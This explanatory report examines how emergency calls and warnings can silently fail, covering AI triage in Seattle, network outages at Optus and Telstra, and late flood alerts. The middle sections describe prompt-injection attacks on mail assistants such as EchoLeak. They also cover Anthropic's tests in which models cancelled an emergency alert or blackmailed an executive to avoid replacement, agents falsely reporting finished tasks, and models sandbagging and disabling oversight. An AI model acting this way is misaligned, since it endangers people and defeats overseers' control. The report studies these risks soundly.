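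The department would also have trouble finding out. Scoggins told the council that the transferred calls "are now out of our system", and KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported that he acknowledged a gap in oversight. A failure could easily go unnoticed, because the department can see the ambulance it has kept free but not how long the transferred caller waits. Some other cities with nurse lines track the ambulances that nurses order and set time limits for them. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants Seattle to track its own.

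For more than two years the department neither told callers about the AI nor put it through a public review. Corti advertised its work in Seattle, and The Urbanist mentioned a test of Corti in an article on the city's AI pilots, but callers were unlikely to know. In 2019, a city technology officer had warned the department that AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions, and recommended planning to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reported that her recommendations led to almost no action. In her memo, she listed accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts have since called for the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. The memo is evidence that the department knew of the risk, but showing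 that the AI has treated any group of callers worse would take outcome figures, which the department lacked.

The department has handled another Corti product differently. Since August 2026 it has been piloting an app that transcribes what crews and patients say at the scene. Under the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews tell patients about the transcription where they can, and patients may refuse. Crews also check the transcript before the AI extracts anything from it. Asking for consent at the start of a 911 call would take time that some callers don't have, but the department could post a notice on its website without delaying calls.

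### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, to set the order of dispatch, or to triage emergency patients. High-risk systems remain legal, but developers must manage the risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use such a system to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

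A prompt like Seattle's and a tool like the one in New Orleans would probably both fall into this category, because they classify emergency calls. Simple transcription may fall outside it, since the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027. The original Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. European callers may wait several years for the full protection, depending on when their call centre bought its software.

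### When everyone calls at once

A tool that takes only overflow calls has very little to do on most days and a great deal to do in a disaster. Suppose the flood town's call centre has ten call-takers, each call lasts two minutes on average, and an AI system takes every call that arrives when all ten are busy. This rule is broader than the one in New Orleans. Suppose also that the AI mishandles 1% of its calls on an ordinary day and 3% in a flood, when callers describe things it has rarely met. With calls arriving at random, a standard queueing formula gives these results:

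| | Ordinary hour | Flood hour |
|---|---|---|
| Calls arriving | 100 | 600 |
| Calls the AI takes | About one every six hours | About 320 an hour |
| Share the AI mishandles | 1% | 3% |
| Mishandled calls | One every 25 days | About ten an hour |

Calls rise sixfold, but mistakes rise several thousandfold, mainly because the AI goes from taking almost no calls to taking more than half. Months of good results on ordinary days would give little warning of this. Human review also shrinks just as it becomes more useful. A supervisor could listen to all four of the AI's calls on an ordinary day, but in the flood hour the AI takes 320 and the supervisor is probably busy answering the phone.

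The assumption that the AI makes more mistakes in a flood is a guess, but there is a reason for it. In a normal week, one in 100 calls about a neighbour who isn't answering the phone might be serious, compared with one in five on the evening of the flood. A system trained on normal weeks would keep ranking these calls near the bottom, including the one about the old man at number 14, unless somebody changed its settings. Call-takers could make the same mistake at first, but ten people who can hear the rain and talk to each other have a fair chance of noticing that these calls are now more likely to be serious.

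On these numbers, though, the centre would do worse without the AI. Ten call-takers can handle at most 300 two-minute calls in an hour, so at least 300 of the 600 callers would still be waiting when the hour ended or would have given up. Ten mishandled calls are much better than 300 unanswered ones, and using the AI would still be better if its error rate were several times higher.

That comparison assumes that a mishandled call does about as much harm as an unanswered one. A mishandled call could do more, because a caller who gets no answer may try again or ask a neighbour with a boat, while one who hears that crews already know will probably hang up and wait. The AI would be safer if it could take an address and a description but could not end a call as duplicate or minor until a person had looked at it. Some callers would wait longer, but they would all still be on a list for a call-taker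 to read.

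## Who could make an assistant withhold or distort messages on purpose?

The flood town's warning ended up among the newsletters by mistake. To put it there on purpose, an outside attacker, the company that runs the assistant or a misaligned model would need access to the residents' assistants, the ability to change how they treat a message, and a motive.

### Instructions hidden in a message

A mail assistant built on a language model receives a single piece of text containing the developer's instructions, such as "summarise these messages and put urgent ones at the top", followed by the messages. In a prompt injection, someone hides another instruction in one of those messages. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the assistant to approve it for interview,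 and the assistant may do so, even though the candidate has never had access to the recruiter's computer.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats data as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers to limit the damage instead. He likes the rule that an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more powers than the stranger would. That would stop the email from making the assistant delete other mail. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant that sorts mail, because it has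 to decide how prominently to show every stranger's email.

Security researchers have found several such flaws in Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office software. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes one called EchoLeak. An attacker could exploit it by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the recipient never opened the email. Copilot would read it in the background, collect sensitive information from the recipient's other files and conceal where the instructions had come from. The security company Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft took about five months to fix it and said it had not affected any customers.

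Another flaw let text hidden in an email change Copilot's summary of it, according to tests by the security company Permiso reported in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026). Outlook's summary button sometimes detected the hidden instructions and refused to summarise the email. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to reproduce the attacker's text, and could add a false security alert to an otherwise normal summary. Andi Ahmeti of Permiso said the alert was much more convincing in the assistant's own panel than in an email. GCVE (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as affecting versions only up to particular releases, which implies that Microsoft has fixed it in later ones.

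Permiso's attack changed the summary of the attacker's own email. To suppress the county's warning, an attacker would need to change how the assistant treats someone else's message. EchoLeak suggests this is possible, since one email changed what Copilot did with other files. An assistant that summarises a thread or ranks an inbox also reads messages from different senders together, so a malicious reply in the residents' group chat might distort the summary of everyone else's messages. This is an inference from how the systems work, and neither attack suppressed a warning.

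A later flaw in Outlook Copilot let an attacker who already had an account carry out "tampering". STAR Labs' *Outlook Copilot* (2026) lists an official fix and no known exploitation. It rates the effect on data integrity as low and on availability as none, so the flaw did not give attackers a way to cut people off from their mail.

### Could one attack reach a whole town?

An attacker can email a thousand people almost as easily as one. According to GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed EchoLeak as automatable, meaning that an attacker could repeat it against many targets without working on each by hand. CISA classed the summary flaw as not automatable, and recorded no exploitation of either. An attack on a whole town would also require most residents to use an assistant with the same flaw. Large shared services make that more likely, but Microsoft also fixed EchoLeak for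 all its customers without their having to do anything.

A malicious instruction could also spread from one assistant to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) studies how a single trigger might make many AI agents fail together. An attacker could plant the instruction before the software's release, add it later to stored memory or shared documents, or make agents pass it on in their messages. Researchers have demonstrated the last route with email assistants, but only in controlled tests.

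Matsuoka's calculation shows why testing one kind of agent at a time can be misleading. In his example, the instruction would die out within either of two kinds of agent alone. But because each kind also infects the other, the number of affected agents grows by about 9% with each round of spreading and doubles in about eight rounds. Isolating agents from outside messages and preventing the instruction from persisting in memory cuts the growth factor from 1.092 to 0.381, so the outbreak soon ends. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real assistants.

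Most real prompt injections have been much cruder. In April 2026 Google reported a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Many of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions for AI systems to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these attempts were mostly unsophisticated and often looked like experiments. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media and all private email, so attacks on mail assistants could be more common or more advanced than the search suggests.

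The motives in these cases were mostly mischief, advertising or theft. A thief would gain more from copying a resident's bank details than from hiding a flood warning. An extortionist or a hostile state might have a reason to hide one, but nobody in these cases tried to.

### What a company can change

The company that runs an assistant can make it withhold or distort messages without having to trick it. The company writes the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives before the user's text. It also sets the rules for ranking messages and can replace the model with a new version. A change to any of these can reach millions of users at once.

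A small change to a ranking rule could be enough to hide a warning. Suppose a mail assistant scores messages for urgency from 0 to 100, puts those that score at least 70 at the top, and gives the county's flood warning 72. If the company raises the cut-off to 75, the warning drops from the top of every user's inbox. On an ordinary day, users would only see a slightly shorter list of urgent messages. An engineer who didn't know about the flood might make the change to reduce clutter, and the edit would look the same if somebody who did know made it.

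Grok is a documented example of how much a system prompt can change an assistant's answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), early in 2025 Grok was naming Donald Trump and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, as leading sources of misinformation on X. Those answers soon became milder. xAI admitted that somebody had changed the system prompt to protect the two men, and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

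Early on 14 May, another change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" and said an employee's change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company restored the old prompt and promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

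Either a single employee could change what Grok told everyone without the company's approval, as xAI's account implies, or somebody senior approved the change. Outsiders could not tell from Grok's answers which was true.

The May change was easy to notice because Grok kept raising the subject in public. The earlier change removed something from Grok's answers, which is closer to withholding a warning, and its effects were harder to trace. In tests in April, Grok still avoided its former criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI might have used other controls, such as retraining the model. Publishing the system prompt would not reveal such controls or a change to a ranking rule.

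An operator's control can also be imprecise. After further changes in July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Hall, an expert quoted in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), said that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. A company that told its assistant to avoid alarming people might therefore suppress more or fewer warnings than it intended.

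Grok was answering questions rather than carrying messages between people, so it is only an analogy for what an assistant's operator could do in the flood town. Most companies would have little to gain from hiding an evacuation order and would risk lawsuits and losing customers if anyone found out. A government facing mass protests could have a much stronger motive to withhold or distort messages, as past state censorship and platform blocking suggest, and might be able to order a company to do it.

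### Models that cancelled an emergency alert

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how Anthropic placed 16 leading models from several companies in simulated workplaces. Each model acted as an email agent that could read a simulated company's messages and take actions such as sending email. In some versions the model had an explicit goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails then revealed that the simulated company planned to replace the model, or that the company's goals conflicted with the model's.

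One scenario is unusually close to the worry about emergency messages. In it, an executive named Kyle, who planned to replace the model, was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen. An automatic alert to the emergency services had to pass through the model, which could cancel alerts it classified as unimportant. On average, the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time.

| Harmful action | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
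|---|---|---|
| Blackmail the executive (five models) | 79% | 96%, Claude Opus 4 |
| Leak company secrets (all 16 models) | 4%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99–100%, several models |
| Cancel the emergency alert | 0%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 94%, DeepSeek-R1 |

The models seem to have misbehaved because of the threat or the conflict, not at random. When neither was present, none attempted blackmail, and only one model leaked a secret, in 1% of its responses. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included the point that cancelling the alert would stop Kyle from replacing the model, although Salib warns that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's behaviour.

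Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave few options. In some of them, emails said that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, so peaceful persuasion looked hopeless. Salib thinks many models would otherwise have tried persuasion before blackmail. The models may also have recognised the server-room story as fiction. When Anthropic asked them to consider whether they were in a test, they behaved better when they suspected they were. That could mean the tests understate the danger, but a model might also play along with an implausible story in ways it wouldn't with real people. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an assistant would cancel a real alert. They also describe models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

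Salib argues that conflicts like these will be common in the real world because companies often replace their models. But a mail assistant in the flood town has no obvious reason to treat the warning as a threat. A conflict is easier to imagine at a riverside factory, where an assistant told to keep production on schedule receives an order to evacuate, though whether it would hide the order is conjecture.

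The simulated harm would also be easy to notice, because cancelling an alert leaves a record and, in this scenario, the executive dies. The tests are evidence that some models will take a harmful action when it serves a goal, but not that they can weaken a whole town's response without anyone noticing.

### An agent that disabled its own email

An AI agent can also cut off communication by clumsily trying to do what somebody asked. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and wide control over their computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks looking for the agents' weaknesses.

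A researcher called Natalie asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. When Ash let slip that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked again. Ash then disabled its local email client and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Ash's owner, a different researcher, had not approved any of this.

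If Ash had been handling the flood officer's mail, its reset might have stopped the warnings as completely as a deliberate block. But Ash proposed the reset openly and asked Natalie to confirm it, and losing its email didn't help it achieve anything else. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. An investigator who found missing mail and a false report could easily mistake such a failure for a cover-up.

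One way to distinguish accidental from deliberate harm is to change what the agent stands to gain. In Anthropic's tests, blackmail and leaks almost disappeared when the threat or conflict was removed. An assistant that loses messages by accident should lose newsletters as well as warnings, and should also lose them when there is no crisis. If it loses only messages that obstruct a particular goal, a deliberate cause is more likely, though an attacker or operator could produce the same pattern.

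Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and did not measure how often they do. They gave the agents more freedom than the software's own security advice recommends, and let outsiders talk to them directly. Most agents also showed little initiative, and usually waited for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. An early instruction to check email led to repeated replies to messages that had already been answered. Agents like these would struggle to carry out a subtle plan against a town.

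### The full argument in five premises

The claim that AI could deliberately and secretly weaken a collective response needs all five of these premises:

1. Most of the people who need to act receive important messages through AI intermediaries.
2. Enough of those intermediaries have the same aim or the same controller.
3. The controller, or the models themselves, can recognise when interference would matter.
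4. The interference is strong enough to make the group fail, but subtle enough that people don't recognise it.
5. Nobody detects it in time to use another channel.

The first premise is already partly true because Gmail summarises long threads by default for many users. Alerts sent by cell broadcast still bypass these systems, so an attacker or operator could do more damage to the replies and offers of help that follow than to the alerts themselves. The premise is most plausible within a single organisation, where everyone may have the same assistant.

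Competition between companies makes the second premise harder to satisfy. In the sandbag example, losing 20 of the officer's 100 calls cut the chance of success to about one in four. If one company's assistant caused all 20 losses, then the fewer volunteers it served, the larger the fraction of their calls it would have to lose.

| Volunteers who use the assistant | Share of their calls it must lose |
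|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 20 | 100% |

If an assistant had 25 users, causing 20 losses would leave four out of five of them without a call while nearly everyone else got one, and neighbours could discover the problem by talking to each other. An assistant with fewer than 20 users couldn't cause 20 losses. It could do more damage with fewer losses by withholding calls from the keenest volunteers, but it would have to know who they were.

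An operator already controls every copy of its assistant, whereas an outside attacker has to reach each copy or find a way to spread between them. Copies of a misaligned model might behave alike without communicating, because they share their training. Some researchers worry that AI agents could collude or fail together, but evidence of this is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

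An attacker or operator who follows the news can easily recognise the critical moment. An attacker could also plant a hidden instruction in advance. Matsuoka notes that a trigger can be a date, a place or a combination of ordinary terms, so the first flood warning might activate the instruction.

A model could recognise a flood warning too, but an assistant that sees only one person's inbox wouldn't know that the officer needs 60 people or how many others have already missed the call. Separate sessions therefore make careful planning difficult. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Good test results are only limited reassurance, because a model that behaves well in tests could behave differently in a real emergency.

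The fourth premise requires precise control over how many messages are lost. The sandbag team usually copes with losing 10% of its calls, but almost always fails if it loses 30%. Somebody who wanted to stop the team without attracting attention would need to know roughly how many calls it could lose before failing. The known examples don't show this kind of control. Grok's behaviour in May was absurd, Ash disabled its own email, and the models in Anthropic's test cancelled the alert outright. The best evidence for subtlety comes from experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. But it is much simpler for one model to underperform in one test than to coordinate small losses across a town.

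### Would anyone find out by eight o'clock?

The last premise is more likely to hold in a short emergency. Users noticed Grok's fixation on South Africa on the day it began, but xAI didn't explain it until late the next day. The flood officer had less than four hours between the first warning and the expected flood. Logs can help investigators establish what happened, and David C recommends recording a model's full inputs and outputs. He also points out that attackers usually need several attempts, so failed attempts can expose them. But somebody has to read the logs in time, and if the operator is the one withholding or distorting messages, it also controls the logs.

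A misaligned model might interfere with the people or systems monitoring it. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight systems, then made false statements about what they had done. They also report that models showing such behaviour typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

A larger operation is harder to keep secret. Suppose each lost message has a 1% chance of making somebody raise the alarm the same evening, independently of the others. With 20 lost messages, the chance of at least one alarm is about 18%. With 200 it is about 87%, and with 2,000 it is almost certain. A secret attempt to weaken an entire country's response would therefore be much more likely to fail than one aimed at a single town or call centre. One alarm might not be enough, though, if people dismissed it as a problem with one person's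 phone.

Scepticism is most justified about a misaligned model acting alone. It would have to treat the crisis as a reason to interfere, cause the right amount of damage through many separate conversations, and avoid leaving clear evidence in logs that people at the company can read. An operator could interfere much more easily because it can see across accounts, choose when to act and make one change for everyone. Its greatest obstacles are lack of motive, employees who might object and the risk of exposure.

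None of these incidents or tests is a real case of an AI system secretly degrading people's messages to pursue its own aims. Matsuoka found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, of the full attack he models, in which many agents carry a hidden instruction and cause destruction together. Such an attack is different from withholding messages and easier to notice, so his review can't rule out smaller cases. The closest real example of deliberate withholding is the change to Grok's prompt in early 2025, but a person made that change, and it concerned political answers rather than emergency messages.

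Experts disagree about how much harm misaligned models could eventually do. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Much of the disagreement is about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not operate independently for long enough to cause such a loss of control. They also found that the length of tasks these systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months, so that judgement may soon be out of date.

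A town's flood response could fail long before AI reached that level. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, people can lose control when AI disrupts what they are doing, even if no AI gains control of anything. Distorted or late information can cause this by leading people to make decisions about a situation that has changed or never existed. Residents would lose some control if the flood warning arrived after the water, whether an attacker, a company, a model or a mistake had delayed it.

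## What do network outages and failed warnings show about losses nobody sees?

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers locked a gateway in the network of Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, to prepare for a routine upgrade. For about 14 hours, most of the emergency calls that needed that gateway failed. Ordinary calls found another route, so the network looked normal to the people running it. No AI intermediary was involved, but this is one of the best-documented silent failures in an emergency service.

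Australians call Triple Zero (000) in an emergency. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian*, phone companies carry these calls to their rival Telstra, which answers them all and transfers them to the relevant state's police, fire or ambulance service.

### A cautious step that blocked emergency calls

Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, which control the traffic passing between parts of a network. The first 15 upgrades went well. Before the 16th, an engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution". Isolating it is safe only if somebody diverts the traffic first. Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that left out this step, and three of its engineers reviewed the choice without noticing the omission. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025),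 a commentary on the independent review that Kerry Schott led for Optus, points out that the decision to isolate the equipment was meant to reduce risk but increased it.

The engineers also split the work across two nights, locking the gateway on the first and planning the upgrade for the second. If they had done everything in one session, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours, according to reports from the trade newsletter CommsDay that TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, republished.

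Phones making ordinary calls lost their connection briefly and then registered through another gateway. Each emergency call, however, needed a fresh registration. When that failed, the phone had to select another gateway, another company's network or an older radio technology. Of 605 emergency calls, 84 connected by another path within Optus, 66 connected through a rival network and 455 never connected.

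### Why most phones did not switch to another network

An emergency call should be able to use any mobile network within range, a fallback that engineers call camping on. This is straightforward when a phone has lost its own network altogether. But in this outage phones could still make ordinary calls through Optus, so the only sign of trouble was that emergency calls failed.

In laboratory tests described in Schott's review, Apple phones usually tried a second address if the network rejected an emergency call within 10 seconds, and they often succeeded. If they got no response for 10 to 12 seconds, they began looking for a 3G network, although Australia had shut down its 3G networks. Some then reached another company's network after 40 to 60 seconds, and some never did. Samsung phones often tried several routes at once, but their successful calls frequently took just as long. iTnews' *Optus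 review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* quotes Schott's view that people in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long when they hear only silence.

A timer may have made phones less likely to switch networks. Optus had cut the time its network spent trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, because some Google phones could not retry after a failed emergency call. Other Australian networks use 150 to 600 seconds, and Optus has since gone back to 600. Schott called the timer the only significant difference between Optus and its rivals in handling emergency calls. But the rivals did not have the same fault that day, so nobody knows how many of their customers' phones would have switched. Schott asked the whole industry to investigate.

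### Thirteen hours of missed signs

The outage did produce warning signs. An alert went off within minutes of the upgrade starting, and Nokia's engineers took it for a side effect of the work. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus staff asked Nokia whether the two were connected, but nobody investigated. Checks after the upgrade showed more calls failing, and the engineers missed that too.

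Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to some states. The 605 calls averaged about 43 an hour, and only about 11 an hour connected. Counting the calls that needed the locked gateway separately would have shown that drop clearly, at least once people woke up and began calling in normal numbers.

Telstra had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It answers about 32,000 emergency calls on an average day, or roughly 18,700 in 14 hours, so the 455 missing calls would have been about 2.4% of the total. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra's systems showed nothing unusual, because its call numbers vary by at least that much from day to day. The 66 calls that arrived over other networks did not stand out either.

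Between 10:13am and 2:11pm, five customers told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero, and one asked for advice about buying a new phone. The staff who took these calls followed a script about whether the caller was in immediate danger, and did not pass on any of the reports. AI triage that scores each call only for urgency could similarly miss a pattern across calls.

At 1:31pm South Australia's ambulance service told Optus that something was wrong, and Optus finally made test calls. It declared a major incident at 1:51pm and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20pm. Emergency calls worked again within minutes, so the repair took less than an hour once Optus knew what to look for.

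Even then, Optus did not know how much it had lost. At about 2:20pm it sent Telstra two text messages. One said the problem had existed "possibly since 3am", though it had begun about three hours earlier, and the other said about ten calls were affected. Optus then sent an email to a mistyped address, and when it sent the email again, it gave a repair time a day in the future. Optus also told the federal communications department that up to ten calls had failed, according to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

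Early counts in other outages have also been too low. An earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, affected about 10 million customers, and the company first thought 228 emergency calls had failed. The figure later rose to about 2,700 (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*). An operator can easily undercount calls that never reached its counting equipment.

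The reported number of deaths, by contrast, has fallen. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that early accounts linked four deaths to the 2025 outage. Chisholm put the number at three in October 2025, and Optus later put it at two. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that coroners were still investigating in September 2026. Someone whose family could not get through might have died even if the call had connected, so two is not yet a count of deaths the outage caused.

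### Outages that everybody noticed

Ten months later Telstra had a much larger outage of its own, which affected 8.8 million phone users, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored warning signs before massive outage*. On 8 July 2026 technicians replaced part of a server in Melbourne that supplied the mobile network with the time. When the server restarted, a satellite-timing card that lacked an important software update began sending out a date in 2006.

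Telstra had two more of these servers, in Sydney and Perth, but they did not protect the network because all three shared one fault, making this a common-cause failure. The servers could take their time from one another and even from equipment they were supposed to supply. The wrong date spread until most of the available clocks had it, and equipment that used the majority time then adopted it too. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), the external investigation, traces the fault to changes Telstra made in 2020.

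In the Telstra outage, a server malfunctioned at 2:50am, and many alarms were coming in by 4:20am. Nine minutes later, another system flagged the outage because so many customers were searching the web for news of it. By mid-morning, South Australia Police were telling people who could not reach Triple Zero to find another phone or get help from neighbours (*Telstra outage*, 2026). Optus customers got no such advice during an outage ten months earlier, because nobody who could have given it knew they needed it.

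TelSoc (2026) gives the figures that Telstra presented to a Senate hearing. During the outage 58,835 emergency calls connected and 604 did not, though 172 of the unsuccessful callers then got through on another network. Telstra arranged a check on every caller:

| Result of the check | Callers |
|---|---|
| Did not need help | 335 |
| Emergency services already there or already contacted | 102 |
| Referred back to emergency services | 23 |
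| Could not be reached, so passed to police | 144 |

These checks matter because some callers still needed help and had not managed to get it, as shown by the 23 people referred back to emergency services. SBS News' *Revealed* (2026) says investigators later found eight more failed calls, and that Telstra reported no adverse outcomes for those either.

Even in this very visible outage, some failures were hard to detect. Medical alarms and personal safety devices generally look like ordinary data connections on Telstra's systems, so the company had little way to tell how many had stopped working. Its first test calls to Triple Zero also succeeded, which could have misled anyone into thinking the service was fine.

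AT&T's mobile network failed across the United States on 22 February 2024 after an employee made a configuration error. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the network disconnected every device within three minutes. The outage lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. Many iPhones displayed "SOS" in place of the signal bars, so people knew at a glance that something was wrong.

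Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, lost almost its whole network on 8 July 2022 when staff removed a filter and a flood of routing data overwhelmed its central equipment. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day. The failure was obvious to everyone, but Rogers' engineers struggled to diagnose it because their network management tools depended on the same network. They took about 14 hours to reach the logs they needed to identify the cause. Because the radio masts stayed on, many phones kept trying to call 911 through Rogers instead of switching to another network. A man in Hamilton, Ontario, told reporters that he could not get through while his sister was dying.

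### How long silent and visible failures lasted

| Outage | Before the operator recognised it | Before most service returned | Emergency calls that never connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optus, 2025 | About 13 hours | About 14 hours | 455 |
| Telstra, 2026 | 90 minutes | About 9 hours | About 430 |
| AT&T, 2024 | Minutes | At least 12 hours | More than 25,000 |
| Rogers, 2022 | Minutes | About a day | No published total |

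Optus took about 13 hours to notice a fault that it could fix in less than an hour, while AT&T and Rogers noticed theirs almost at once and spent the rest of the time on repairs. Optus's silent failure was not the longest outage, but the company could have avoided nearly all the damage by detecting it earlier. Earlier detection would have helped AT&T much less, because it reversed its faulty change in about two hours and then spent many more reconnecting phones.

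The two Australian outages left similar numbers of emergency callers unable to connect. Optus linked two deaths to its silent failure, while Telstra reported no harm from its visible one. This fits the idea that people cope better when they know about a failure, because they can look for another phone and the operator can start checking on callers the same morning.

But the numbers are too small to establish this. If each lost call had carried the same risk in both outages, two deaths in 455, there would still have been about a 15% chance of no deaths among Telstra's roughly 430 lost calls. Telstra's callers may also have had less serious emergencies, or been luckier in finding a neighbour's phone to use.

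### Warnings that arrived late

Delays in public warnings are often harder to notice than failed calls, because people who have not received a warning rarely know they should have. In Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood warning at 1:14am. At 4:22am, according to dispatch audio obtained by the San Antonio television station KSAT, a firefighter asked the sheriff's office to send a message through CodeRED, the county's alert service. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents received the message more than an hour later, and others not until mid-morning.

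More than 100 people died in the county. That month, the county's emergency management coordinator testified to state legislators that he had been ill and asleep. CodeRED could have sent a message at 4:22am, but the approval procedure delayed it. An earlier message would not have saved everyone, because people had to sign up for the alerts, many were asleep, and mobile coverage along the river was poor.

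The delay in Valencia, Spain, was longer. On 29 October 2024 the national weather agency issued its highest warning for heavy rain early in the morning. The regional government did not send an alert to phones until 8:11pm, more than twelve hours later, when water had already swept through several towns. The cell broadcast system worked once the government used it. More than 220 people died in the province, and a judge opened a criminal investigation into the officials responsible.

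Hawaii had the opposite problem on 13 January 2018. A worker at the state's emergency management agency mistook an unannounced drill for a real missile attack and sent an alert to phones across the islands at 8:07am. Officials established within minutes that there was no missile. The agency cancelled further transmission at 8:12am, but this did not help people who had already received the alert. It had no correction prepared and was unsure whether it was allowed to send one by the same route, so the correction did not reach phones until 8:45am, 38 minutes after the false alarm. In its report, the FCC blamed both the worker's mistake and the agency's lack of safeguards.

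No one's phone was broken in any of these three cases. In Valencia and Hawaii, officials had the information and a working channel but lost time deciding whether and how to use it. An AI intermediary that delayed a message for an hour would harm the recipient as much as a supervisor who took an hour to approve it. But an inquiry can later question the supervisor, and the county can change the approval rule the next day.

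### One supplier, many towns

CodeRED, an alert service used by local governments across the United States, failed in November 2025 when a ransomware group attacked the company that runs it. On the same day, many of those governments lost their main way of sending alerts. They turned to social media, the federal alert system or police officers knocking on doors. No deaths are known to have resulted, possibly because no major local disaster coincided with the attack.

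The governments knew that CodeRED was down, but residents who had signed up and received no alerts could easily have assumed that there was no emergency. After the attack, the company rebuilt the service from a backup dated 31 March 2025, so people who had registered between April and November were missing from the restored list. Unless they signed up again, they could miss a warning without realising it, even months after the outage ended.

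Shorter failures are common at American emergency call centres. In Intrado's *2026 State of the 9-1-1 Industry Report* (2026), 90% of centres had experienced a system outage in the previous year. Intrado sells emergency-call technology, so it benefits when centres worry about their equipment. A 2025 survey by NENA and Carbyne, an Intrado competitor, found a similar 88%, up from 75% the year before, as EMS1 reported. The surveys come from different companies, so the difference between 88% and 90% does not show a trend. Neither percentage measures how long the outages lasted or whether any callers failed to get through, and a centre whose backup took over within a minute could still have answered yes.

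### Was it the technology or the people?

A technical change set off each of the four network outages, but human decisions turned those changes into emergencies. Telstra had received notice of the missing update in 2022 and a reminder in January 2026. Its staff had judged the update unnecessary because the server did not rely on the timing card. In October 2025 technicians switched the server to that card to solve another problem, and nobody recorded the change or revisited the earlier decision. On the night of the outage, support staff could not find out that anyone had been working on the server, and the two engineers who knew most about the work were on compulsory rest.

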